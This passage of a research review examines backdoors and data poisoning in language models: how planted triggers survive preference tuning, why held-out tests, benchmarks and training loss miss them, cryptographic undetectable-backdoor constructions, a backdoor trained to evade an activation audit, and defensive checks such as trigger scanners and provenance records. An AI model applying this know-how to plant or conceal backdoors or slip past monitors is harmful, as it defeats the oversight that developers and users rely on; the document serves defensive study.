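With DPO, poisoning the judgements alone could make the attack succeed most of the time. On the smallest model, poisoning 1.5% of them gave 92.8% success with clean fine-tuning data. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the judgements gave 100%. Sanderson and colleagues count both cases as 1.5% in total, but the percentages come from different datasets, so they don't represent the same number of poisoned examples. The gain from 92.8% to 100% is much smaller than the change with PPO, where poisoning either dataset alone was not enough.

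#### Did the backdoor go dormant?

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference tuning deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it, but their two-stage experiments don't quite show this. Those runs used poisoned preference tuning in place of clean preference tuning, so they didn't test whether a backdoor could recover after a clean stage. The results show instead that poisoned judgements can keep an existing backdoor working.

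Their three-stage experiment is a better test. They poisoned the fine-tuning data, applied clean DPO, and then applied PPO with poisoned judgements. The clean stage largely suppressed the backdoor, and the later poison did not bring it back. This suggests that clean preference tuning can sometimes give lasting protection, although the pirate experiment shows that suppressed behaviour can also return.

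The strongest results also depended on both datasets using the same trigger. In simulations of separate attackers using different triggers, the trigger planted during fine-tuning had only a small effect after DPO and no measurable effect after PPO. Two unrelated attackers would therefore be unlikely to help each other by accident. A single attacker who can reach both datasets is a more realistic concern, especially if one company supplies both.

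#### What this means for checking data sources

Suppose a team buys example answers from one supplier and preference judgements from another. It trains a test model on the new answers, then on judgements it already trusts, and finds nothing wrong. It trains another on trusted answers, then on the new judgements, and again finds nothing wrong. Both findings may be correct, but each test used trusted data in place of the other new dataset, and the released model will train on both new datasets.

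The team therefore also needs to test a model trained on both sources together, and to repeat the test when either source changes. Even this test may miss a backdoor if none of the prompts contains the trigger. The team should also record which suppliers contribute to more than one stage.

### Why the studies disagree

The type of planted behaviour probably explains part of the conflict. In earlier work described by Souly and colleagues, Zhang and others planted several backdoors in pre-training and then applied standard later training. A backdoor that produced gibberish survived, while one that made the model comply with harmful requests mostly did not. Safety training gives a model many examples of refusing harmful requests, but it is unlikely to include any that correct gibberish after a rare cue.

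The experiments with DPO fit this explanation. Sanderson and colleagues and Hu and colleagues drew their safety judgements from the same public collection. Clean DPO nearly eliminated compliance with harmful requests in Sanderson and colleagues' experiment, but in Hu and colleagues' it barely affected a backdoor that ran a harmful command (92.0% before, 91.3% after). The comparison isn't exact, because Sanderson and colleagues used a learning rate five times higher and added their poison during fine-tuning instead of pre-training.

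The subject of the clean data also affects how well planted behaviour survives. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) found that behaviours planted for useful purposes often survived further training on similar instructions but could weaken when the new data was code. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) applied DPO to a poisoned 3-billion-parameter reasoning model, using 10,000 examples of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning. Attack success fell but stayed above 50%, and the model also became worse at its ordinary tasks. Data that conflicts with planted behaviour may also conflict with useful skills.

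Model size had no consistent effect on how well planted behaviour survived later training. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary-text trigger's final success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%, but planted preferences between companies faded more in larger models. Zhan and colleagues found no steady trend with size. Chance also had a large effect. Three training runs of Hu and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model, with the same trigger and contamination rate, ended with success rates between 24.4% and 83.5%.

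Souly and colleagues needed up to 100,000 clean, unrelated examples before their backdoor almost stopped working. Zhan and colleagues still found harmful commands after 3,000 updates on programming tasks. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model on a few thousand support conversations therefore has little reason to expect this to remove an existing backdoor.

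## Why held-out tests usually miss the poison

A company that can't rely on later training to remove planted behaviour has to find it by testing, usually with a held-out evaluation. Such an evaluation predicts well how the model will do on more examples of the same kind, but it is a poor way to find behaviour that affects only a few inputs. A poisoned model sometimes scores higher than a clean one.

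### What the score estimates

A held-out score estimates average performance on inputs like those in the test set. If a model has a probability p of answering a random input correctly, its score on n test examples varies around p with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a model that is right 90% of the time, the standard error of its accuracy on a test of 1,000 examples is about 0.95 percentage points, so two equally good models could easily score 89% and 91%.

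Poison changes the average only through the inputs it affects:

p = (1 − r)a + rb,

where r is the share of inputs that the poison affects, a is the accuracy on all other inputs, and b is the accuracy on the affected ones. Suppose both accuracies start at 90% and r is 0.1%. An attacker who reduces b to zero without changing a lowers the average from 90% to 89.91%.

### Rare targets

A furniture shop's support model might give a planted answer whenever someone asks about one particular lamp. If a fraction r of messages ask about the lamp, the probability that a random test of n messages includes none of them is (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is 0.1% and n is 1,000, that is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. The table gives the probability that a test contains at least one input that triggers the planted answer.

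| Share of inputs affected | 100 test examples | 1,000 test examples | 10,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even a test that includes the lamp may not reveal the poison. One changed answer moves the score on 1,000 examples by 0.1 percentage points, about a ninth of the standard error. Someone reading the roughly 100 wrong answers could also mistake the planted one for an ordinary error. The shop would need to test about 440,000 messages for a fall of 0.09 points to be twice the standard error.

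Testing the old and new models on the same questions removes some of this noise, because neither model gets a harder set. But fine-tuning also changes many answers for reasons unrelated to poisoning. If the new model corrects 40 old mistakes and makes 30 new ones, the answer about the lamp is one of those 30, and the overall score still rises.

Searching the answers for a particular behaviour takes far fewer examples than looking for a change in the score. If n random tests show no case of it, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence (the rule of three). Pallakonda and colleagues applied this rule to agents trained only on clean data. The agents issued no harmful commands in 12,000 tests, so the true rate was probably below 0.025%. The shop could likewise rule out a rate of 0.1% with 3,000 messages. However, the researchers knew which command to look for, while the shop has no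 reason to suspect the lamp.

#### When the trigger never appears

If a backdoor's trigger never occurs in ordinary text, a test made of ordinary text won't activate the backdoor, even if the test is large and is repeated after every training stage.

Pallakonda and colleagues measured this directly by giving their agents the same requests with and without the cue. The requests came from conversations they had kept out of training.

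| Model | Correct commands, no cue | Harmful command, no cue | Harmful command, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, clean training | 87.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 billion parameters, poisoned training | 88.0% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| 8 billion parameters, clean training | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 billion parameters, poisoned training | 89.3% | 0.6% | 99.7% |

A buyer who saw only the first column of results would have chosen the poisoned model at both sizes, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Here the attacker trains and publishes the whole model, which is model poisoning, but the backdoor came from the training examples.

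A test that graded only the agents' replies to the user would have missed the attack even when the cue was present. In the main test, none of the poisoned agents' replies mentioned the harmful command. When the same command and its result were already in the conversation, an unmodified model mentioned the command in more than 90% of replies. The poisoned agents had learned to leave it out because none of the replies in their training data mentioned it.

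### Test sets drawn from the contaminated data

Developers often set aside a random sample of their data as a test set and train on the rest. If 1% of the data is poisoned, about 1% of the test set will be too, and the attacker will have supplied the "correct" answers for those examples.

Take a test of 1,000 examples, ten of them poisoned. Two models each answer 891 of the 990 clean questions correctly. One has learned the poison and matches all ten of the attacker's answers, so it scores 90.1%. The other gives honest answers to those ten questions and scores 89.1%. In general, the advantage is

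q(s − c),

where q is the poisoned share of the test set, and s and c are the shares of its poisoned answers that the poisoned and clean models match. With ten poisoned examples in 1,000, the advantage can't exceed one point.

One point is too little to raise suspicion, but it can determine which of two similar models ranks higher. It could also make a useful defence look harmful. Suppose a developer filters the training data but not the test set. If the filter works, the new model stops giving the attacker's answers and its score falls by up to a point. The developer might conclude that the filter had removed valuable examples.

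No one appears to have measured how much contaminated test sets distort results in practice. The experiments described so far generally used separate clean and triggered tests, which the researchers could build because they had planted the poison themselves.

Unlike a clean test set, a contaminated one contains inputs that the poison affects, which can help reveal the attack. If trusted staff answered the test questions again without seeing the original answers, they would disagree with the attacker on mislabelled examples, and the model's planted answers would count as errors. This wouldn't expose clean-label poison, and it would help little with open-ended writing, because a poem isn't wrong for mentioning an unexpected country.

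Splitting the data by contributor doesn't solve the problem. If all the poison came from one account and that account's examples went into training, the test wouldn't unfairly favor the poisoned model, but it might contain no affected inputs.

### Benchmarks for other abilities

Companies also use public benchmarks, which avoid the problem of a contaminated test split because their questions come from elsewhere. But these benchmarks measure abilities such as school science or common sense, which an attacker usually has no interest in changing.

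Souly and colleagues compared one of their Llama models, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, with the original model and with one fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without poison. They used 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain science questions, PIQA tests common sense about the physical world, and XSTest measures how often a model wrongly refuses harmless questions that look harmful.

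| Benchmark | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge, correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA, correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest, refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

The poisoned model beat the clean fine-tuned one on all three tests of knowledge and reasoning, by 25 points on ARC-Easy. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the drop from the original scores to the answer format. The benchmarks are multiple-choice, but the fine-tuning data contained only free-form answers, and the fine-tuned models sometimes explained an answer instead of giving its letter. The researchers suggest the poisoned model may have kept more of its ability because its training data was more varied. That data also contained refusals of harmful requests, which the clean set lacked.

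With only 100 questions per benchmark, chance could explain the smaller gaps between the two fine-tuned models. The ARC-Easy gap is too large to be chance, but it comes from a single pair of models, and another pair might have given a different result. The table is therefore weak evidence that poison raises benchmark scores, and better evidence that harmless differences between datasets can change scores much more than a backdoor does.

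The XSTest result could even give a false sense of safety. The poisoned model refused more harmless questions than either of the others, so it might look overly cautious, but it complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present.

The differences were smaller in other comparisons. Souly and colleagues also ran eight benchmarks on a Pythia model with the language-switching backdoor after some further clean training. None of its scores differed from the clean model's by more than one point. The average difference in PoisonForge was about the same.

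Pallakonda and colleagues tested their models on 18 benchmarks, including tests of coding, tool use and safety. Their original 4-billion-parameter model averaged 52.1%. Clean fine-tuning reduced this to 44.9%, and supervised fine-tuning with poison reduced it to 45.5%. Nearly all of the poisoned model's fall came from fine-tuning itself, so comparing it only with the original model would overstate the poison's effect. The poisoned and clean versions of the 8-billion-parameter model differed by almost eight points on one safety benchmark. This was the only sizeable gap among the four safety and factual benchmarks that the researchers examined for signs of poisoning, and they couldn't rule out chance because they had only one clean model for comparison.

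*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares models fine-tuned with and without poison from contributors. Perplexity barely changed, and most scores for BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, moved by less than one point. In three comparisons, BLEU fell by 2.3 to 2.9 points. On a maths dataset, for example, one model's score dropped from 35.4 to 32.5. The researchers could see that drop because they had also trained a clean version of the model. A company normally has only the version trained on the data it collected, so it would see a score of 32.5 and could not know that clean data would have given 35.4.

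### Training loss

Developers also watch the training loss, which normally falls as training proceeds. A sudden jump can reveal a corrupted file or a badly chosen setting. The loss is much less useful for telling whether the model has learned a backdoor.

The best evidence comes from the four runs by Pallakonda and colleagues that differed only in their random seed.

| Final training loss | Attack success rate |
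|---|---|
| 0.2743 | 99.7% |
| 0.2763 | 88.6% |
| 0.2767 | 99.6% |
| 0.2809 | 23.1% |

The losses of the four runs differ by less than 0.007. The run with the weakest backdoor had the highest loss, as one would expect if it had learned less of the poison. But a developer usually sees only one run, and a loss of 0.2809 looks no more or less suspicious than 0.2743.

Such a small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in behaviour because the loss is an average over every token the model learns to write. Suppose a response has 500 tokens, and one of them determines whether the agent adds the harmful command. In these tests the agent always chose the most probable token, so it would never add the command if the harmful choice had a probability of 45% and the safe one 55%, and would always add it if those probabilities were reversed. The reversal lowers the loss on that token from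 −log 0.45, about 0.80, to −log 0.55, about 0.60, which lowers the average over the response by only 0.0004.

These runs were close to the boundary between success and failure, where small differences matter most. All four also used poisoned data, so they show only that the loss failed to reveal which backdoors had worked. Loss on individual examples can be more informative, but only early in training, as Wan and colleagues found when they used it to filter out mislabelled reviews.

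### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests can find some of the poisoning that ordinary tests miss, but not all of it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can build a classifier with a backdoor that no efficient test will detect.

In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the firm has kept a secret key. With the key, it can work out a tiny change to any application, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, that makes the model approve the loan. The firm could sell this service to applicants.

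#### Hiding a backdoor from tests

The first construction uses digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key sign a message so that anyone can check the signature but nobody else can forge one. The trainer adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the added component changes the classifier's output. Otherwise the output stays the same.

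A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two classifiers differ, so the classifier's held-out score is practically the same with or without the backdoor. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

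The guarantee holds against someone who can only run the classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from a person who inspects the network, although even that person couldn't find an input that activates it.

#### Hiding a backdoor from inspection

The second construction survives inspection of the weights and the training data, but it works only for certain simple networks. One type classifies an input x by the sign of

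Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

An honest trainer draws the numbers in gᵢ and bᵢ at random and then learns the weights wᵢ from data. A malicious trainer follows the same procedure but draws each gᵢ from a rigged distribution that contains a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to x then shifts every gᵢ·x by almost exactly one half plus some whole number, and the whole number doesn't affect the cosine. Since cos(2π(z + ½)) = −cos(2πz), every term changes sign, and so does the classifier's answer.

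Telling the rigged numbers from ordinary ones would require solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve these problems, and post-quantum encryption relies on the same family of problems. Unlike with the signature version, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other, then use it on any other input.

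#### Why the proof doesn't cover someone who only supplies data

In the first construction the trainer adds a component to the network, and in the second the trainer controls the random numbers used in training. A customer, reviewer or dataset contributor can't do either. Someone who only contributes examples has to rely on the victim's training to produce the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that data poisoning would probably fail to meet their stronger standard, because earlier work had found that it leaves statistical traces inside a model.

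Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a more specific limit on the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. The proof assumes that this rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If training on those examples produces a model that reacts to the right inputs, the model has learned the rule, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it about as well by repeating the process. A rule that is too hard for anyone to learn from examples can't be planted this way.

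Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using one secret rule that was easy to learn and one that was hard. With 10,000 triggered examples of the easy rule, the attacker's models applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy on new inputs, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. With the hard rule, both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had partly memorised their training examples but hadn't learned a rule that worked on new ones. Three backdoor attacks from earlier research, designed to evade particular detectors, were also about as easy to recover as to plant.

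This result helps an investigator who already has many examples of the trigger, but not a company with an ordinary held-out test. The proof assumes the defender has the model's weights and a representative set of inputs, each marked as a trigger or not. Kaneko also distinguishes recovering a trigger rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and proves nothing about detection. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who tailors the wording of the poisoned inputs to a secret key, though no known poisoning attack has achieved cryptographic secrecy that way.

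An organisation that downloads a finished model is closer to the bank's position, because its supplier may have controlled the architecture and the random numbers as well as the data. But the construction that inspection can't detect applies to small networks with one hidden layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether something similar would work for other popular training methods.

### When ordinary tests find the poison

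Ordinary evaluation works much better when the poison affects many inputs. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes models that continued pre-training on text containing false facts. At later stages, a model still gave the planted answer, but its explanations turned into repetitive loops and unrelated fragments, which anyone who tried the model would have noticed. The researchers suspect that it had forgotten its earlier instruction training, so the false facts may not have caused the collapse directly.

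A backdoor can also leak, meaning that the planted behaviour appears without the trigger. The table shows how leakage fell as Pallakonda and colleagues added clean examples to the training set. It covers only the runs in which the backdoor worked.

| Clean training examples | Median rate of harmful commands without the cue |
|---|---|
| 795 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 0.5% |
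| 2,386 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 0.3% |

In the first two groups, a few ordinary requests would usually expose the problem. Even if only 0.3% of requests produced a harmful command, a test of 1,000 requests would have a 95% chance of producing at least one. The overall score would hardly change, but someone who checked the commands could find it.

Trigger-free poisoning is the easiest kind to catch if the test includes the affected task. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned one version of GPT-4o entirely on poisoned answers to make it discourage vaccination, and another on clean answers. They tested both on real patient notes and three medical benchmarks.

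| Test | Trained on clean answers | Trained on poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends vaccination | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| MedQA, correct | 81.9% | 78.9% |
| MedMCQA, correct | 73.6% | 69.9% |
| PubMedQA, correct | 64.3% | 62.3% |

If a hospital asked each model about 50 patients, the clean model would probably recommend vaccination for nearly all of them and the poisoned model for about ten, a difference obvious without a statistical test.

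The researchers call the benchmark differences negligible, which is slightly too strong. The 3.7-point drop on MedMCQA is more than three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the drop is far smaller than the change in vaccination advice, and a hospital without the clean version for comparison could easily mistake 69.9% for the model's normal score. To catch the problem reliably, someone has to think of testing vaccination advice. When OpenAI approved the GPT-4o update that flattered users, none of the tests it relied on measured flattery.

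## What defenders can check and what it costs

Ordinary tests miss so much poison that defenders need other checks on the data and the trained model. Most data checks require few resources, but researchers have rarely measured how much poison these checks stop. They have better measurements for model checks, though some come from models trained on far more poison than an outsider could easily plant.

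### Checking the data before training

| Check | What it can establish | Channels it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Record of origin | Who supplied an example, and when | All, especially shared datasets |
| Fixed and hashed version | Nobody has changed the data since the developer saved it | Scraped pages, shared datasets |
| Limit per contributor | No single account or site supplied more than a set number of examples | Support conversations, reviews, ratings, scraped pages |
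| Separate rating and selection | The person who rated a response did not decide whether to train on it | Ratings, support conversations with satisfaction scores |
| Review of unusual clusters | Some examples resemble one another, or share a label, more than expected | Reviews, shared datasets, scraped pages |

#### Records and saved versions

A record of where each example came from is most useful once someone has found a problem. Suppose a firm learns in June that a contractor for one of its data vendors has been writing slanted answers since March. If every example carries its author and date, the firm can delete that contractor's 80 examples and see which models trained on them. Without the record, it may have to discard everything the vendor supplied. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and their partners recommend a signed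 record that people can add to but not alter.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a case where such a record would help. They report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used to train its R1 model. Users could then bypass the model's safeguards. With good records, a developer could find all the examples from those repositories and leave them out of the next version.

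A hash can reveal only changes made after the developer saved the data, so it won't detect poison that was already in the file. The NSA advises developers to check the stored data's certificate at each training run, and to stop the run and audit the data if the check fails. This takes very little work for a saved dataset.

#### Limits on contributors

If a company takes at most five examples from each account, someone who wants to plant 50 needs ten accounts. That is an obstacle if each account requires a purchase, but hardly one if accounts are free. The limit also discards honest data. A business customer who sends 300 support tickets a year would contribute only five of them.

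For scraped data, the NSA suggests checking whether sites agree, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if many websites show them together. An attacker then has to control many sites. Networks such as Pravda publish the same material on many sites, so a developer should count independent owners, not web addresses. The rule would also remove many true statements, such as a small public garden's opening hours, which may appear only on its own site.

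#### Separating rating from selection

In Hillel and colleagues' attack, the same person wrote the prompt and gave the thumbs up, and the result went straight into the training set. A company can prevent this by using ratings only to choose which conversations to review, then having staff who can't see the ratings decide whether each reply was correct. Reviewing 2,000 replies at one minute each takes about 33 hours.

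This stops false praise only if the reviewer can recognise a bad answer. A support employee can check an answer about a returns policy, but finding a security flaw in working code takes a security specialist or a program that searches for flaws.

#### Unusual examples

The NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al., 2025) describes several ways to look for examples that differ from the rest. One early method tests each example in turn and drops it if adding it to the training data makes the model less accurate. This method is suited to catching poison meant to make a model worse at everything, but it would probably keep the poems in PoisonForge, which barely changed the models' benchmark scores.

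Other methods group examples by their internal representation in a model, which can expose the poisoned ones if they form their own cluster. NIST notes that cleaning the data works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of it. Someone checking product reviews might notice that 500 of them praise one kettle in similar words, but could easily miss 50 in a set of 100,000. Content filtering alone has failed against some published attacks.

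#### What a good filter leaves behind

Suppose a dataset contains 100,000 clean examples and 50 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 90% of the poisoned examples but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones.

| | Removed | Left in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples | 45 | 5 |
| Clean examples | 1,000 | 99,000 |

Only about 4% of the 1,045 flagged examples are poisoned. Reading them all at two minutes each would take about 35 hours. Deleting them unread is faster and removes only 1% of the clean data. However, filters often flag unusual writing, so that 1% may include many of the examples from customers who write in a dialect or have a rare complaint.

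The five remaining poisoned examples make up about 0.005% of the dataset. If their effect depends on their share of the data, collecting more clean data would weaken them further. If it depends on their number, the 99,000 clean examples give little protection, and almost all of the defence comes from having removed 45 of the 50 poisoned examples. Five is well below the 50 or so that several backdoors needed in fine-tuning, but in PoisonForge's much smaller dataset, ten were enough to change how models wrote poems.

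The 90% is also an average, so if one person wrote all 50 examples in the same way, the filter might catch nearly all of them or nearly none.

#### Training many models and letting them vote

One kind of defence described by NIST comes with a guarantee. It divides the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and combines the classifiers' answers. Each example enters only one part, so it can affect only one classifier.

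Suppose a company trains 101 ticket routers this way, and 90 of them send a certain ticket to the delivery team while 11 send it to billing. To make billing win 51 to 50, an attacker would have to change 40 votes, which takes at least 40 poisoned examples. In general, if the winner has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, the attacker must change more than (*a* − *b*)/2 votes, or exactly that many if a tie is enough.

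To get this guarantee, the company has to run all 101 routers. Each learns from only about 1% of the data, so it will probably make more mistakes. The method also works much better for a short list of answers than for free text, where the models would rarely write the same reply.

### Checking the trained model

Some changes to training also weaken poison, such as computing the loss on prompts as well as responses. A developer who knows what the planted behaviour is can reduce it with corrective examples. The checks below are for developers who don't know whether anything is wrong with their trained model.

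#### Comparing with a model trained on trusted data

In the simplest comparison, the company trains two models with the same settings, one on all the data and the other only on data it trusts. It then asks both the same questions and looks for topics on which their answers differ. This method needs no access to the models' internals, so it also works with a fine-tuning service.

Yang and colleagues' two versions of GPT-4o gave very different advice on vaccination, which shows how obvious the difference can be. But the researchers knew which topic to test, so their experiment doesn't measure how often a comparison would detect an unknown problem. It also doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, which matters because two clean models trained on different data will disagree about some things too.

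The company can look for the source of a difference by retraining the model repeatedly, leaving out one supplier's data each time. With ten suppliers, this takes ten extra training runs. Finding poison that works only when two suppliers' data are combined may require testing pairs of suppliers, and ten suppliers make 45 pairs. Most companies could afford this only for small models or for a few suppliers they have reason to doubt.

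#### Searching for a trigger

A team at Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for a trigger without knowing what it is. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models often memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gives a model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, collects 510 outputs, and picks out fragments that recur. It then places each fragment before ordinary questions and computes

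L = γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div,

where γ, δ and ζ are weights. L_attn is low if the model pays little attention to the fragment while processing the rest of the question. L_ent is low if the model has become unusually certain about what to write. L_div is low if its normal answer has become improbable. The scanner keeps the ten fragments with the lowest totals and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

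It doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed sentence. It detected 36 of them (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models backdoored to write insecure code. The researchers compared it with two other recent scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on the fixed-sentence backdoor.

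| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 21%, a test of this size would produce no false alarms about one time in 20. The five backdoored models that the scanner missed scored close to zero, so they looked clean.

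The training data also made detection easier. For the fixed sentence, half of about 2,600 training examples were poisoned. The scanner depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples, and a model trained on 1,300 of them may memorise them much better than one trained on 50 among 10,000.

Only the first steps of the scanner work without knowledge of the target behaviour, though Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner needs none. They used different weights and a different final test for each of the two backdoors. For the fixed sentence, they measured whether the model's answers to different questions became alike, and for code, they used a program that finds security flaws. Someone scanning an unknown model would have to run a test for each kind of behaviour they could think of, and each extra test could raise a false alarm.

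The scanner requires no retraining, but it needs the model's files. A company can therefore scan models it has downloaded or trained itself, but not models it can reach only through an online service. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several, and says it works best on backdoors with a fixed response and may miss other kinds.

Triggers based on meaning are harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew what the backdoor did, tried to use a model's internals to reconstruct triggers such as a certain year. They succeeded with simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

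#### Inspecting internal activations

Defenders can detect unusual behaviour from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text, even if the model hasn't memorised the poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorised examples in a model they had backdoored. About 5% of that model's training examples contained the trigger, a tenth of the share in Microsoft's main test.

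Their method starts with a public model that the auditor believes to be clean. The auditor trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so this reference model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The auditor then gives both models a new prompt x and computes

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(r, m)),

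where r and m are the activations of the reference and the suspect at the prompt's last token, and the sum runs over the layers. The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction, so a high score marks a prompt that the suspect handles differently.

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts, mostly on everyday topics. One backdoor responded only to obsessive enthusiasm for a series of novels. The group about those novels ranked first even though it didn't fully meet that condition, so an auditor who didn't know the trigger would have known where to look.

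In all eight backdoored models, prompts that contained the trigger scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. But an auditor wouldn't have those prompts, so the ranking of the groups better indicates how useful the method would be. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The lowest score came from a model whose trigger was an arbitrary string, which has no related topics for the auditor to test. The researchers had also included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them.

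The method has no false-alarm rate because it doesn't classify models as clean or backdoored. It would produce a top ten for a clean model too, so a person has to decide whether anything in the list is suspicious. Each audit requires the suspect model's weights and a short fine-tuning run. All the models tested had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

When Haselhorst and colleagues trained one backdoored model to evade the check, the backdoor worked only 13% to 48% of the time, down from 100%. They take this as a sign that hiding a backdoor damages it. But the training also moved the most relevant group from first place to between 9th and 86th, and a backdoor that works half the time can still do harm.

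Other researchers use activations to catch a backdoor when it is triggered. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, recognised planted misbehaviour with an AUROC above 99%. Given one triggered input and one ordinary input chosen at random, the probe would score the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. AUROC doesn't measure how many false alarms a company would get in a day, which depends on where it sets the threshold and how rare triggered inputs are. Another limitation is that the models were built for the experiment.

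Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, likewise separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but they already knew the triggers. They found that the internal features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour that follows, so switching off those features may not stop the backdoor.

#### Monitoring behaviour in use

A company can monitor a model's answers and actions without access to its weights. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should keep logs that would reveal manipulated feedback and poisoned content entering a live system. They describe what to record but do not cover attacks during training. They did not test the monitoring they propose, so they report no detection or false-alarm rates.

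The NSA suggests that a slow decline in performance probably comes from ordinary changes in the input, while an abrupt decline probably comes from an attack. This distinction may help detect poison meant to degrade a model's overall performance, but it helps little with most backdoors. A harmless change in a company's own software can also cause a sudden drop.

Companies can limit the damage even if they never detect the poison. NIST recommends treating a model as an untrusted part of a system. For example, a coding agent might need a person's permission before it runs a downloaded program. This rule works whether the command came from poisoned training data, a prompt injection or an ordinary mistake. Each request takes the user some time, and the rule fails if people approve requests without reading them. Checking factual answers against a trusted source, such as the medical knowledge graph,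 can also limit the damage.

### The cost of repairing a model

After an alarm, a developer may try to remove the backdoor instead of training a new model. Researchers usually report how much accuracy the poisoned model loses during this repair. Xu and colleagues point out that this figure combines the effect of removing the poison with the effect the repair would have on any model, so they ran the same repairs on near-identical image classifiers trained with ten poisoned images or fewer, too few for the attack to work.

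Seven of eight repairs lowered the accuracy of these essentially clean classifiers, by averages ranging from 0.13 percentage points for fine-tuning to 5.70 for a method called I-BAU. The eighth ruined the classifier. Accuracy falls more when a developer has little clean data. One method, which removes parts of the network and then fine-tunes it, lowered accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 with all of it.

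One of the seven repair methods changes a model only if its own detector finds a backdoor, so it usually leaves a clean classifier alone. When Xu and colleagues forced the repair on a clean classifier, accuracy fell by 3.40 points. A false alarm causes the same loss, and a company that repairs every model as a precaution loses that accuracy each time. The figures come from small image classifiers, so the losses in a language model could be quite different.

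A repair may also be designed for the wrong attack. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues tested attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning against each other. Defences made for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another, and the results depended on the model.

### What official guidance asks for

The NSA and its partners recommend more than most small companies now do. They want datasets to be signed, data to be checked for anomalies before every round of fine-tuning, and user feedback to meet the same security standards as other training data. They suggest that buyers consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of known poison. They advise organisations that can't afford to check web-crawled data not to use it until there are better ways of establishing trust. The agencies call filtering "a best-effort endeavor"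 and don't prescribe a method.

They also advise adding clean data to outnumber the poison. Souly and colleagues' experiments, published several months later, suggest that unrelated clean data may do little against a backdoor.

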